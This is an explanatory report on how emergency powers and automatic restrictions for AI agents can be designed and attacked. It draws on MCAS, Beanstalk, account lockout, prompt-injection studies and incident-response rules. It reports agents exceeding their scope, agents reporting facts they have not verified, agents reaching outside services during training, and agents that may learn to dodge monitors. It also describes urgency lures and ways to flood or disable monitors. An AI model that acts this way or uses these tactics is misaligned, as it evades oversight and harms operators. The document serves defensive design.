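On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. By then the pilots knew about MCAS, and they switched off the motor. But MCAS had already moved the stabilizer, and the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move it back by hand. They evidently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days.

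US regulators approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column. Pilots also have to train in a simulator for a false activation.

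When two sensors disagree, MCAS can be shut off even if nobody knows which one is wrong, because the pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The same rule suits an agent if leaving it with only its normal authority is tolerable. If the company's monitor reports an outage but the provider's status service doesn't, the agent should get no extra authority until somebody finds out why they disagree.

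Boeing had limited how far each activation could move the stabilizer, but not the total movement. The stabilizer's full nose-down range was less than five degrees, so two unopposed activations could use up most of it. A 60-minute emergency grant that renews itself for as long as the alarm sounds has the same flaw, because a broken sensor could leave the agent with emergency powers all night. The limit should therefore apply to the whole incident, and any extension should require a new approval.

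### Emergency powers for agents or only for people

One way to expand an agent's authority is to define its emergency powers in advance, inside the ceiling. The Emergency level on the server agent's ladder works this way. Before any outage, the company chooses the powers, tests them, and writes down the conditions for using them. During an outage, it only has to decide whether those conditions hold. However, nobody can list every emergency beforehand, and an agent with the wrong powers is little help.

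*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) reserves emergency overrides for people. In this design, the agent never holds credentials that can change the company's live systems. It proposes an action, and an approval service signs a certificate for that exact action. A separate program, the broker, checks the certificate and the current state of the system. It then creates a short-lived credential and uses it to carry out the action. An operator who needs to bypass this process signs an emergency request. The broker checks the operator's signature and a separate emergency policy, raises an alert and keeps a permanent record.

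This protects the emergency path from a hijacked agent only if the agent can't reach the operators' credentials, which He and Yu assume. The company has to ensure this. For example, if an engineer once typed an emergency password into a command that was logged, the server agent can read that password.

An outage of the broker blocks every change by every agent, so human operators need a way to make changes themselves. But the broker also checks the operators' emergency signatures, so the company needs another means of access that works when the broker is down. People can also misuse an override, and He and Yu explicitly don't assume that every administrator is trustworthy.

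In the researchers' tests, the broker blocked all the unauthorized changes in nine types of attack or fault, with 1,000 cases of each. The researchers built both the prototype and the tests, and they simulated some of the faults. The broker's check on the system's current state could be a problem in emergencies. At its strictest setting, the broker rejected every action whose target had changed since approval, even if only a label or description was different. This affected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload, but the share could be much higher during an outage, when engineers and programs are changing many things at once. The company would have to specify which changes matter for each emergency action.

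Agents can still do emergency work when only people can skip the normal checks through the human-only path. The approval service could certify an agent's restoration of a database during an outage just as it certifies a routine change. The agent would then be using an exceptional power under the normal checks.

An agent can reasonably receive a power in advance if the company has rehearsed the action, can reverse it, and would lose a lot by waiting for a person. Only people should change the monitor, the ceiling or the broker, because a mistake there would remove the protection against further mistakes. This division seems better than a ban on all emergency powers for agents.

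### A grant to restore one database

The 3:20 a.m. outage shows how small an emergency grant can be. The Emergency level would also let the server agent change firewall rules, which it doesn't need for this repair. The company has therefore prepared a narrower grant and rehearsed it:

| Part of the grant | Setting |
|---|---|
| Action | One restoration of the payment database |
| Source | The 3:00 a.m. backup, which the agent may read but not change |
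| Destination | One new, empty server in a second data center |
| Network | No outside connections from the new server |
| Excluded | Changing the old database or sending customers to the new one |
| End | When the restoration finishes, or after 60 minutes |

By 3:24, two monitoring programs outside the failed data center have been unable to reach the database for three minutes, and the provider's status service confirms the outage. The agent can't influence any of these sources. The engineer gets a message with the evidence and the proposed grant, and approves the grant at 3:27.

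A broker like He and Yu's starts the restoration a minute later. On Amazon's cloud, the shortest credential it can create lasts 15 minutes, while the restoration takes 40. The restoration can continue after the credential expires if a single call starts the job and the provider then carries it out. After the credential expires at 3:43, the agent only needs to read the job's progress. If the restoration is still running when the grant ends, the company can let it finish, because no customer is using the new database yet.

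The copy is ready at 4:08, and the grant ends. The agent reports the number of records and the time of the latest payment, which is just before 3:00. Payments from the 20 minutes before the failure are missing. The engineer has to decide whether to go live without them or wait for the old data center. The grant does not let the agent send customers to the new database, because if both databases accepted payments at the same time, each would soon contain payments that the other lacked.

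If nobody answers the message, the company could let the restoration start automatically under a rule that a person approved in advance. This is weaker approval than a decision made at the time, but it is easier to defend because the agent's added authority is narrow. The agent can't damage the old database or the backup, so a mistake costs about $2,000. If waiting would cost $25,000, the threshold is the 7% calculated earlier, compared with 91% for the firewall power in the earlier example.

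The lower threshold greatly reduces the evidence the company needs. With the invented detector from the earlier calculations, the odds of a crisis after an alarm are about 1 to 105. Independent evidence, such as the provider's status report, would have to be about 1,050 times as likely in a real emergency as in a false alarm to justify the firewall power. Restoring the database would require evidence only about eight times as likely.

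After a false alarm, the company is left with a spare copy of its customers' payment data. The agent has no permission to delete databases, so a separate program deletes the copy once the engineer confirms that nobody needs it.

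## Attackers who set off or fake a crisis

People who benefit from the change of authority that follows an alarm may cause the alarm on purpose, which is called adversarial triggering. They can create a real disturbance, for instance by overloading a service until it fails, or fake the signs of one. The error rates given so far cover only accidents, such as a patching night that looks like an attack or the faulty sensors in the 737 MAX crashes.

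### What the attacker wants

| Change the attacker wants | How it helps | Example with the server agent |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | A useful or defensive agent stops working | The agent drops to Read-only and can't restart the services that an intruder is bringing down |
| Expansion | An agent the attacker controls or influences gains emergency powers | A faked outage raises the agent to Emergency, where it can change firewall rules |
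| Distraction | Reviewers are too busy to notice the real attack | Alarms about harmless restarts pile up while customer data leaves the company |

An attacker may also want to keep an alarm silent during a real crisis.

What an attacker can do depends on what they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, distinguish outsiders who use the agent like any other user, people who control material the agent reads, and attackers who have taken over a service it relies on. An outsider usually has to get the agent or its surroundings to set off the alarm, while someone who has taken over the monitoring service can send a false alarm directly.

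Permissions that follow a trust score can be open to all three attacks at once. Shi and colleagues propose allowing an action according to a "safety margin ratio":

SMR = (T_B × T_I) / R_P

Here T_B is the trust in the information the agent has taken in, T_I is the trust in its plan, and R_P is the risk of the action. The agent acts alone above an upper threshold, the system refuses below a lower one, and a person has to confirm in between.

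Suppose the thresholds are 1.0 and 1.5, an action has a risk of 0.5, and both trust scores are 0.9. The ratio is 1.62, so the agent acts alone. If an attacker gets the agent to read a suspicious file and T_B falls to 0.6, the ratio drops to 1.08 and every such action waits for a person. If T_B falls to 0.5, the ratio is 0.9 and the agent can't act at all. An attacker who makes planted material look reliable raises the ratio instead.

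### Why measured error rates stop applying

A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic assumes that harmless cases set off the detector by chance. Suppose an attacker who can raise the alarm at will, and always does, is present in a share a of cases. The remaining cases produce false alarms at the ordinary rate f. The overall rate is then:

(1 − a)f + a

With f = 0.01% and a = 1%, the rate is about 1.01%, a hundredfold increase. Improving the detector hardly helps, because even with f = 0 the rate would be 1%. (These alarms are false in that the reported crisis doesn't exist. The attacker's presence may be a serious problem, but not one that the triggered change of authority would solve.)

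In the earlier example, with one crisis in 10,000 sessions, a detection rate of 95% and an ordinary false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about 49% of alarms would be real. With these attackers, about 0.9% are real. The power to change firewall rules required a precision of about 91%, meaning that about 91% of alarms had to be real. If attackers who can fake the alarm are present in more than about one session in 105,000, the detector can't reach 91% even if it makes no accidental mistakes.

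Testing on harmless sessions can't reveal the problem, because no attacker takes part in them. The company could run 32,000 of them without a false alarm and still know nothing about a.

The average also doesn't account for an attacker's ability to choose the timing. A needless pause may cost $200 on a quiet night and far more during the busiest sale of the year, which is when an attacker would cause one. With a precision of 0.9% and a loss of $200,000 from a missed crisis, automatic pausing is worthwhile only if a needless pause costs less than about $1,900.

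How often attackers fake a crisis depends on what the alarm gives them. Few people would bother to fake an alarm that makes an agent ask before each restart, but many might fake one that opens a firewall. A company therefore can't assume that an error rate measured while a detector only restricts agents will still hold once the detector grants them powers.

### Account lockout

Account lockout is the simplest case of forced restriction. Many services lock an account after several failed logins to stop people from guessing passwords. Anyone who knows the account's name can enter wrong passwords on purpose and lock out its owner.

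MITRE's *CWE-645*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, gives an example from eBay, which displayed the user name of the highest bidder. In the last minutes of an auction, a rival could fail three times to log in under that name, then bid while the leader was locked out. The rival didn't need to break any security feature because, as MITRE's *CAPEC-2* explains, the feature that counters attacks is itself the weakness.

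NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow at most 100 consecutive failures before a service disables the login method, and let agencies set a lower limit. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, so the limit still protects against guessing, and it rarely locks out forgetful owners. An attacker can still lock an owner out on purpose, because a program can fail 100 times almost as easily as three. NIST therefore suggests other measures, including a test to exclude bots, waiting times that grow from 30 seconds to as much as an hour, and checks on whether the attempt comes from the owner's usual IP address or browser.

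Lockouts can also end by themselves. According to NIST's separate rule on failed logins, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7*, automatic lockouts are usually temporary because of the risk of denial of service. But an attacker can trigger another lockout whenever one expires, so repeated 15-minute lockouts may keep an account locked all day.

The server agent's restart alarm has the same weakness. Anyone who can make one service hang repeatedly can set off the alarm, even though each restart is correct. The restriction then removes the agent that was keeping the service running.

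### Flooding the reviewers

An attacker can distract engineers with fake alarms without changing any agent's authority. Suppose the engineers can investigate 20 alarms a day and normally receive about 20. An attacker adds 180 fake ones. If the engineers pick at random, the chance that they investigate a given real alarm falls to about 10%. Ranking alarms by severity helps only if the fake ones score lower than the real ones, and the attacker will try to make them score higher.

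The reviewers may also become less careful. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected fewer of the planted dangerous commands as a session went on, even though nobody was trying to tire them out.

False alarms don't tire automated investigators, but they do raise the cost of running them. In the earlier illustration, monitoring added 21% to the computing bill when a light screen passed a tenth of the agents' activity to an investigator. If an attacker made half the activity look suspicious, monitoring would add 101%. A company with a fixed budget would then have to investigate less thoroughly or leave some alarms unexamined. Grouping alarms with the same apparent cause reduces the load, but it also lets an attacker hide a real alarm among similar fake ones.

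### Beanstalk and the borrowed votes

The theft from Beanstalk in April 2022 was a large-scale case of forced expansion. Beanstalk was a financial system on the Ethereum blockchain that issued a digital currency, the Bean, designed to stay worth one dollar. Its users governed it by voting, and they gained voting power by depositing money.

An ordinary proposal took effect only after voting had closed. An "emergency commit" could put a proposal into effect sooner if at least 24 hours had passed since it was submitted and at least two-thirds of the voting power supported it. This worked like a crisis trigger, since meeting a condition unlocked an exceptional power, although the trigger was a vote rather than a sensor and no AI was involved.

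According to gmhacker.eth's *Hack Analysis*, the attacker submitted two proposals a day before the theft. One would transfer Beanstalk's funds to the attacker, and the other would send $250,000 worth of Beans to Ukraine's official donation address. The attacker didn't need a large share of the votes during the 24-hour wait.

The attacker got the votes with a flash loan, which requires no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction or the whole transaction is void. On April 17, the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion and deposited it in Beanstalk. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), this gave the attacker about 80% of the voting power. In the same transaction, the emergency commit went through, the funds moved, and the attacker repaid the lenders.

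*SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch et al., 2024), a survey of attacks on organizations that govern themselves by blockchain votes, puts the damage from the Beanstalk exploit at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. The development team's statement, *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022), reported that the attacker stole about $77 million in assets other than Beanstalk's own. The team destroyed the Beans that remained in the attacker's contract.

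Every vote was genuine under the rules. The two-thirds condition was supposed to show broad support, presumably from people who would have to live with the result, but it measured only deposits at one moment. The 24-hour wait didn't help because it came before the votes existed. If the attacker had needed to hold the deposits for even a minute after the vote, a flash loan would have been useless. As gmhacker.eth points out, this is why the ordinary route was safe from this attack, since nobody could vote on a proposal once voting had closed.

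The Paypers reported that the project's leads admitted they had not measured support in a way that resisted flash loans. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, the auditor, Omniscia, said the exploited code differed from the code it had audited, but the developers rejected that account.

The danger was public knowledge by then. In February 2020, researchers warned Maker, another blockchain project, that flash loans made an attack on its governance easier (*The Decentralized Financial Crisis*, 2020). Within days, Maker activated a 24-hour delay before winning proposals take effect. Feichtinger and colleagues describe another common protection, a delay between the submission of a proposal and the start of voting. A flash loan can't span that delay because it lasts only one transaction.

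After the theft, Beanstalk Farms shut off governance, paused the system and offered the thief $1.8 million for returning 90% of the money, as Morris (2022) reported in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*. The project later moved control to a wallet that several people operate jointly. The emergency route still exists, with the same two-thirds threshold and 24-hour wait, but the project's newer rules, published by Goverland, count votes according to holdings at the time of the proposal and let the wallet's signers disregard a result that a flash loan has distorted.

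The server agent's emergency grant needs the same care. It took effect only after two outside monitors had been unable to reach the payment database for three minutes. If one failed check were enough, an attacker would only need to block the connection for a moment. A longer wait makes a fake outage harder to sustain and easier to notice, but during a real outage each extra minute of waiting costs the company $1,000.

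### Experiments with injected instructions and false urgency

An attacker can also work through the agent by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a log file. The instructions might make the agent behave strangely enough to set off an alarm, or persuade it that there is an emergency.

The largest set of attempts comes from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 advanced models, across 41 scenarios covering coding, computer use and tool calling. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% is a concern when attackers can try repeatedly, because 100 attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 39% of the time if they were independent. Developers have since released newer models,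 and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026.

These are rates for injected instructions of all types. For claims of urgency and authority in particular, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, tested five programs that let a model operate a web browser. All five ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Across 500 tasks, such as shopping and filling in surveys, web pages tried to lure the agent into disclosing data, granting permissions or downloading files. The lures succeeded 67.5% of the time on average:

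| Type of lure | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| An extra step that seems to belong to the task | 76.0% |
| Message from a supposedly trusted source | 75.8% |
| Promise of a reward | 69.8% |
| Claim that most people have agreed | 65.2% |
| Urgency | 62.6% |

Urgency was the least effective on average, but its success rate varied the most, from 43% with one program to 83% with another. The category mixed shopping deadlines with false alarms, such as a notice that an account had been frozen. To examine authority, the researchers removed words such as "government" and "bank" from the pages and left everything else unchanged. The average success rate fell by 14.3%, which is good evidence that the words themselves mattered. The published comparison for urgency is weaker evidence, because the urgent pages differed from the others in more than their urgency.

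*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants. A regulation in their instructions required environmentally certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Of nine ways an employee could press the assistant to break the rule, an urgent deadline worked best, and claims of authority were weaker. The order was reversed in the browser tests. The tasks and models were different, and a purchasing deadline isn't an emergency, so neither ranking reliably predicts how a server agent would react to a false outage.

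Two later results also differ. *ContextLure* (2026) found that rewording injected instructions to sound urgent raised their success rate by 14.9 percentage points on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. Two other rewordings changed it by less than two points. The comparison group also lacked the harmless conversation history that the attack exploited, so the full 14.9 points can't be attributed to urgency. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) added general urgency to 42 or 43 cases for each of three models and found no increase in actions taken without sufficient evidence. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a ten-point increase.

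*Under Pressure* (2026) comes closest to the server agent's situation. Its coding task for small models varies only one message between conditions. In one version, the message claims that the system is down and that every minute affects real users, but it also asks for code that only needs to pass the visible tests. A model that cuts corners may therefore be reacting to the claimed outage or following the request.

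None of these experiments measures the effect of a false emergency claim on its own. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) notes a related gap in earlier benchmarks, which mostly test injected instructions and neglect manipulation through ordinary conversation. A company could test the effect of a false emergency claim on its own agent by repeating the same task with and without one sentence about an outage and counting how often the agent requests or tries to use emergency powers.

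### The agent as an interested party

The server agent may be the first to notice an outage, and it has good access to the evidence. But it also has a stake in what it reports. When it lacks a permission it needs to finish its task, an emergency would grant it. This can bias the agent's report even if the agent isn't malicious, because training rewards agents for finishing tasks.

Agents exceed their instructions even without an attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often coding agents took actions outside the scope of harmless tasks. Removing the text that stated what the user had consented to raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on all three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. An agent that assumes it has permission unless told otherwise may well also treat a minor problem, such as a slow server, as an emergency.

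An agent may also report something it hasn't checked. Lin and colleagues built 656 cases in which an agent had to establish certain facts before acting, such as that a charge was a duplicate before refunding it. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, judged 97.7% of proposed actions correctly when it only had to allow, block or defer them. When it had to gather the evidence itself and then take a single action, it met all the requirements in only 60.3% of cases.

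Their scoring method records which tool result established each fact and what that fact is about. Reading the amount of one charge doesn't count as evidence about another, even if the amounts are equal. The company could similarly require the server agent to name the checks behind an emergency report, then have a separate program repeat them. A failed connection to the test database would not support a claim that the payment database is down.

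The agent's explanation is poor evidence. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) gave models an impossible task and a tool that claimed to restore "equilibrium" but changed nothing. The models' self-reports changed when only the wording of the tool changed. Bad decisions can also come with fluent reasoning. In the purchasing experiment, the reasoning mentioned the rule being broken in 96% of more than 6,000 violations.

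A hijacked agent serves the attacker's interests as well as its own. It can report an outage that doesn't exist, or cause one by repeatedly restarting the database and then ask for the power to repair it. The company should therefore investigate the agent's report, but not count it as any part of the evidence needed to grant that power.

### Defenses against false triggers

**Authenticated signals.** A monitor can sign its messages cryptographically so that an attacker on the network can't forge or alter them. Each message also needs a timestamp and a single-use number, or the attacker could save a genuine alarm and resend it later. But a signature proves only who sent a message. It doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the monitor or caused a real disturbance for it to report. Beanstalk's votes were authentic, for example, and anyone who can reach a login page can cause real failed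 logins.

**Independent channels.** Suppose two detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 1%, their accidental errors are independent, and the trigger requires both. Attackers are present in 1% of cases, as before:

| Detectors the attacker can set off | Rate of false triggers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01% |
| One | 0.02% |
| Both | 1.01% |

An attacker who controls only one detector still has to wait for an error in the other, so the rate only doubles. Most of the protection therefore depends on whether the same attacker can reach both channels. Two monitors that read the same log count as one channel, however different their algorithms are.

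Requiring two detectors to agree works better for expanding an agent's authority than for restricting it. If both must agree before the company restricts a hijacked agent, an attacker can prevent the restriction by disabling one of them. Letting either detector trigger the restriction avoids this, but then an attacker can restrict the agent by setting off just one. When expansion requires agreement, someone who disables one detector can keep the agent from getting emergency powers during a real outage, but the agent still has its normal authority.

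**Limits on how often a trigger can fire.** If each alarm restricts the server agent for an hour, an attacker who repeats the alarm can keep it restricted all day. A limit of two automatic restrictions a day reduces that to two hours. But the attacker could use up the limit with two fake alarms and then begin the real attack, knowing that a third alarm won't restrict the agent. Alarms past the limit should still reach an engineer.

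A limit on emergency grants of authority fails more safely, because an agent that reaches it has less authority. But an attacker might use up the day's only grant before a real outage. The limit also doesn't block the first grant, and the attacker who exploited Beanstalk needed only one.

The eBay trick worked because one person's failed logins locked the account for everybody, including its owner. Blocking logins only from the address that produced the failures would have spared the leading bidder, although an attacker with many addresses could get around this. The equivalent for agents is to restrict only the agent that set off the alarm, or only the task in which it read the suspicious material.

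This makes it harder for attackers to disable 100 agents, unless all 100 read the same planted file. It does little to protect an agent that has no substitute. A company with one agent guarding its network could keep a second ready, with different inputs, so that the same trick is less likely to disable both.

**Alarms that can only reduce authority.** The company can make it a rule that no alarm ever adds a permission. If A_before and A_after are the agent's authority before and after an alarm, the rule is:

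A_after ⪯ A_before

If alarms can never expand the agent's authority, an attacker can't gain new powers by setting off or faking one, and the system doesn't have to tell real alarms from fake ones. Under such a rule, Beanstalk would have had no emergency commit, and the attacker would have had to use the ordinary governance process, where votes borrowed for one transaction were useless.

The rule has to cover the whole system. If restricting the server agent automatically passes its work to a backup agent with wider permissions, the alarm has still expanded authority, and an attacker who controls the backup benefits. The rule also has a drawback in real emergencies, because an agent that needs more authority during an outage would have to get it some way other than through an alarm.

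Under the rule, an attacker can still force an agent down to its lowest authorization level. The harm is limited to what happens while the agent is at that level, but it may still be serious. If the agent's job is to cut compromised machines off from the network, an intruder has a strong reason to set off its alarm first, to keep it from doing so.

The company could protect a few actions from automatic removal, but a hijacked agent would keep them too, so each must be harmless even if an attacker controls the agent. Messaging the engineer is probably safe if the number of messages is limited. Cutting machines off from the network is too risky to protect, because a hijacked agent could disconnect the payment database.

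## Who confirms a crisis and who ends it

In the 3:20 a.m. outage, an engineer was awake to read the evidence and approve the emergency grant. A company also needs rules for alarms that nobody answers, and for deciding when a restricted agent gets its authority back.

### Three ways to confirm an alarm

Under automatic restriction, the detector restricts the agent without human approval, and people investigate the alarm afterward. Under prior approval, the agent keeps its authority until a person confirms the crisis. Under restriction by default, the agent loses its authority at a deadline unless a person rules the alarm false first.

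The choice depends heavily on how many alarms the staff can check. The invented detector from the earlier calculations raises about 100 false alarms a day and catches 0.95 real crises on average, and the engineers can investigate 20 alarms. Suppose they pick alarms at random, take half an hour over each and never make a mistake. A crisis that nobody stops does its $200,000 of damage evenly over five hours, so half an hour's wait costs $20,000. These are the average daily savings after subtracting the cost of needless pauses:

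| Arrangement | Needless pause costs $200 | Needless pause costs $1,200 | Needless pause costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic restriction | $170,000 | $70,000 | −$10,000 |
| Restriction by default | $155,000 | $75,000 | $11,000 |
| Prior approval | $34,000 | $34,000 | $34,000 |

The engineers never reach four-fifths of the alarms. When that happens, the agent carries on under prior approval but pauses under restriction by default. If the engineers could check every alarm in time, both arrangements would save $171,000 a day, so they differ only in how they handle unanswered alarms.

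With these numbers, restriction by default is the best choice only if a needless pause costs between about $950 and $1,700. Below that range, the company may as well pause at once, and above it, the unanswered false alarms become too expensive. If a hijacked agent can do all its damage in ten minutes, only automatic restriction helps.

A reviewer who dismisses every alarm without reading it removes the protection in both arrangements that involve a person, prior approval and restriction by default. A reviewer who doesn't respond removes it only under prior approval, where the agent keeps running until someone confirms the alarm. Attackers can exploit either arrangement by flooding reviewers with fake alarms, which keeps a hijacked agent running under prior approval and pauses healthy agents under restriction by default.

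If the alarm would expand the agent's authority, the expansion should normally require prior approval, so that the agent's authority stays the same if nobody responds. A narrow, rehearsed grant, such as the one for the database restoration, is a reasonable exception.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a version of restriction by default in August 2026. If its monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they raise a highest-priority alert and page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the required pause as immediate.

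OpenAI requires this monitoring when a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, it requires the monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

"Conclusively" is a demanding standard, but the earlier cost comparison supports it when pauses are cheap. When the invented detector raises an alarm, the chance of a crisis is 0.9%, well above the 0.1% that justifies a $200 pause. To dismiss the alarm, the engineers would need evidence that is about ten times as likely to appear in a false alarm as in a real crisis. A record of a security patch released that evening might be enough, but a general feeling that the agent looks fine would not.

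The 30 minutes start when the page is sent, and OpenAI's target for issuing an alert allows another 30 minutes before that, so an activity could continue for an hour even if both limits are met. The rule also relies on people to carry out the pause, so the activity continues if nobody answers the page. In that respect, the rule is weaker than restriction by default in the table, which takes effect at the deadline without anyone acting.

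The September 20 incident showed the weakness of relying on staff, because the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, the rule required a pause about two hours sooner. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, adds that OpenAI later found other agents that had reached outside services by the same route, and that the monitors had not given all of these cases the expected severity. A rule that applies only to highest-priority alerts would not require a pause if the monitors gave a crisis a lower priority.

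Some alerts were also misread. When an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, this was taken as a sign that its attempt to get outside had failed, even though its requests had reached outside services. A reviewer who made the same assumption could dismiss a real alarm for good.

Raj explains that by November a monitor could also send a stop order directly to Control Room. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the other route, in which the system alerts people who investigate and act. A company that uses both has to make clear which alerts trigger a stop order and which go to people, because staff who believe the monitor will stop a run may leave it running.

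### Stops that wait for an administrator

Many commercial products provide a way to stop an agent but leave the decision to the customer. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike introduced an "AI Kill Switch" that lets a customer's security team terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting, and cut off its access to the company's network. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterward what it did.

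CrowdStrike's switch is part of a platform that also monitors agents, so its customers have some help detecting a crisis. They still have to decide what evidence justifies a stop and who may order one. IT Brew discusses who could hold that power over AI built into business software, the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. A vendor may see the same fault at many customers, but it probably doesn't know which of a customer's services would fail if the agent were stopped.

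Uncertainty about who may act can delay the response to a correctly detected crisis. The FedScoop opinion article *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes a hypothetical exercise in which a security team spots an intruder using a stolen account. The analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account, and the person responsible for the affected service wants to know more about the consequences first. The article recommends measuring how long these decisions take in exercises and assigning someone to fix each delay.

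Prior human approval appears to be much more common than automatic blocking. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, asked 418 IT and security professionals what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. Of these, 38% said the action requires human approval, 24% said it must be logged, and 11% said their organization blocks it automatically. The question covered any excess, including trivial ones, so the answers don't show what these organizations would do in a crisis.

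A human check also requires someone to be watching. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey report, found that monitoring was largely periodic (59%). If someone reads the logs only on Mondays, an agent that goes wrong on Tuesday can run for six days before anyone notices. Eighty-two percent of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and people can't monitor agents they don't know about. Token Security, which sells tools for controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so it had an interest in alarming answers.

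### The US practices of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating AI agents. ExecutiveGov explains that the title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs federal agencies to use that term for artificial intelligence in official communications and non-statutory documents. The term doesn't imply that the agents are more intelligent than people.

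The practices are voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, though they may also suit companies that use such agents. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review notes that the document is expressly not legal guidance, but expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

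*NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, from The Vanguard USA, reports that the agencies call for shutdown policies covering unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or have been tampered with. A company that follows the provision on monitors would treat a monitor that stopped working as a reason to stop the agent, even if the agent showed no sign of misbehavior.

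The document recommends first shutting down the affected runs automatically and pausing similar agents, then having people verify the key facts and cross-checking them with models from outside the agent's model family. A model from the same family may share the agent's blind spots. Because similar agents are paused too, a false alarm also interrupts agents that raised no alarm, which a laboratory can usually tolerate more easily than a payment company.

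The document's definition of an incident covers only "uninstructed" actions. Actions that follow an attacker's planted instructions count as instructed, so the hijacked server agent wouldn't qualify. The distinction may help a later investigation, but an engineer watching forty restarts can't yet tell whether an attacker is behind them. A shutdown policy should therefore depend on what the agent is doing and leave the cause to the investigation.

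In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes objects to the NIST document's narrow audience. He writes that about half the incidents four AI developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and that none of the affected organizations he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also notes that the document's monitoring layers omit identity systems, whose logs record what an agent did with its credentials and are harder for the agent to alter.

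NIST is working on broader guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Isolating one machine may also leave an agent free to act through other services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* says the workshop report therefore calls for more attention to containment based on what the agent is authorized to do.

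### Checks before a restart

Hysteresis can determine when to consider restoring an agent's authority, but an hour without alerts proves little if the monitor was broken. The October practices therefore require evidence about the controls as well as the agent. Before a restart, the operator should rebuild the agent from verified copies of its model, code and tool settings, and patch or report the vulnerabilities it exploited. The operator should also confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanism all work.

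The document suggests replaying the incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. This is a useful minimum, but a rule written for one incident will nearly always catch it. If the server agent leaked data through one approved address, the company should also test other addresses and other ways of sending the data.

When an incident happens during training, the recovery should neither reinforce the behavior nor make it harder to detect. For example, a developer who penalizes a model only when the monitor catches it may teach the model to avoid the monitor.

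The agencies recommend documenting the decision and restarting the agent only if senior leadership is satisfied with the remaining risk. This prevents the team whose agent was stopped from quietly turning it back on. But leaders who know little about the incident may approve whatever that team recommends, so an independent reviewer should report directly to the leaders.

A restart can also be partial. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would not return the model involved to training and would use a new run instead. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company could similarly restart the server agent without outside network access and restore that access only after further tests.

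### A duty to stop and a duty to detect

A law can require companies to be able to stop an AI system without requiring them to notice when they should stop it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses both. It applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in hiring, lending and critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can monitor their operation, detect anomalies, override their output, and halt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The halt must leave the system in a safe state, which would rule out, for example, leaving a database migration half-finished.

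Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to monitor them, and to suspend use if they have reason to think that a system presents a risk. Neither article sets a detection rate or a time limit for responding to an alarm. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

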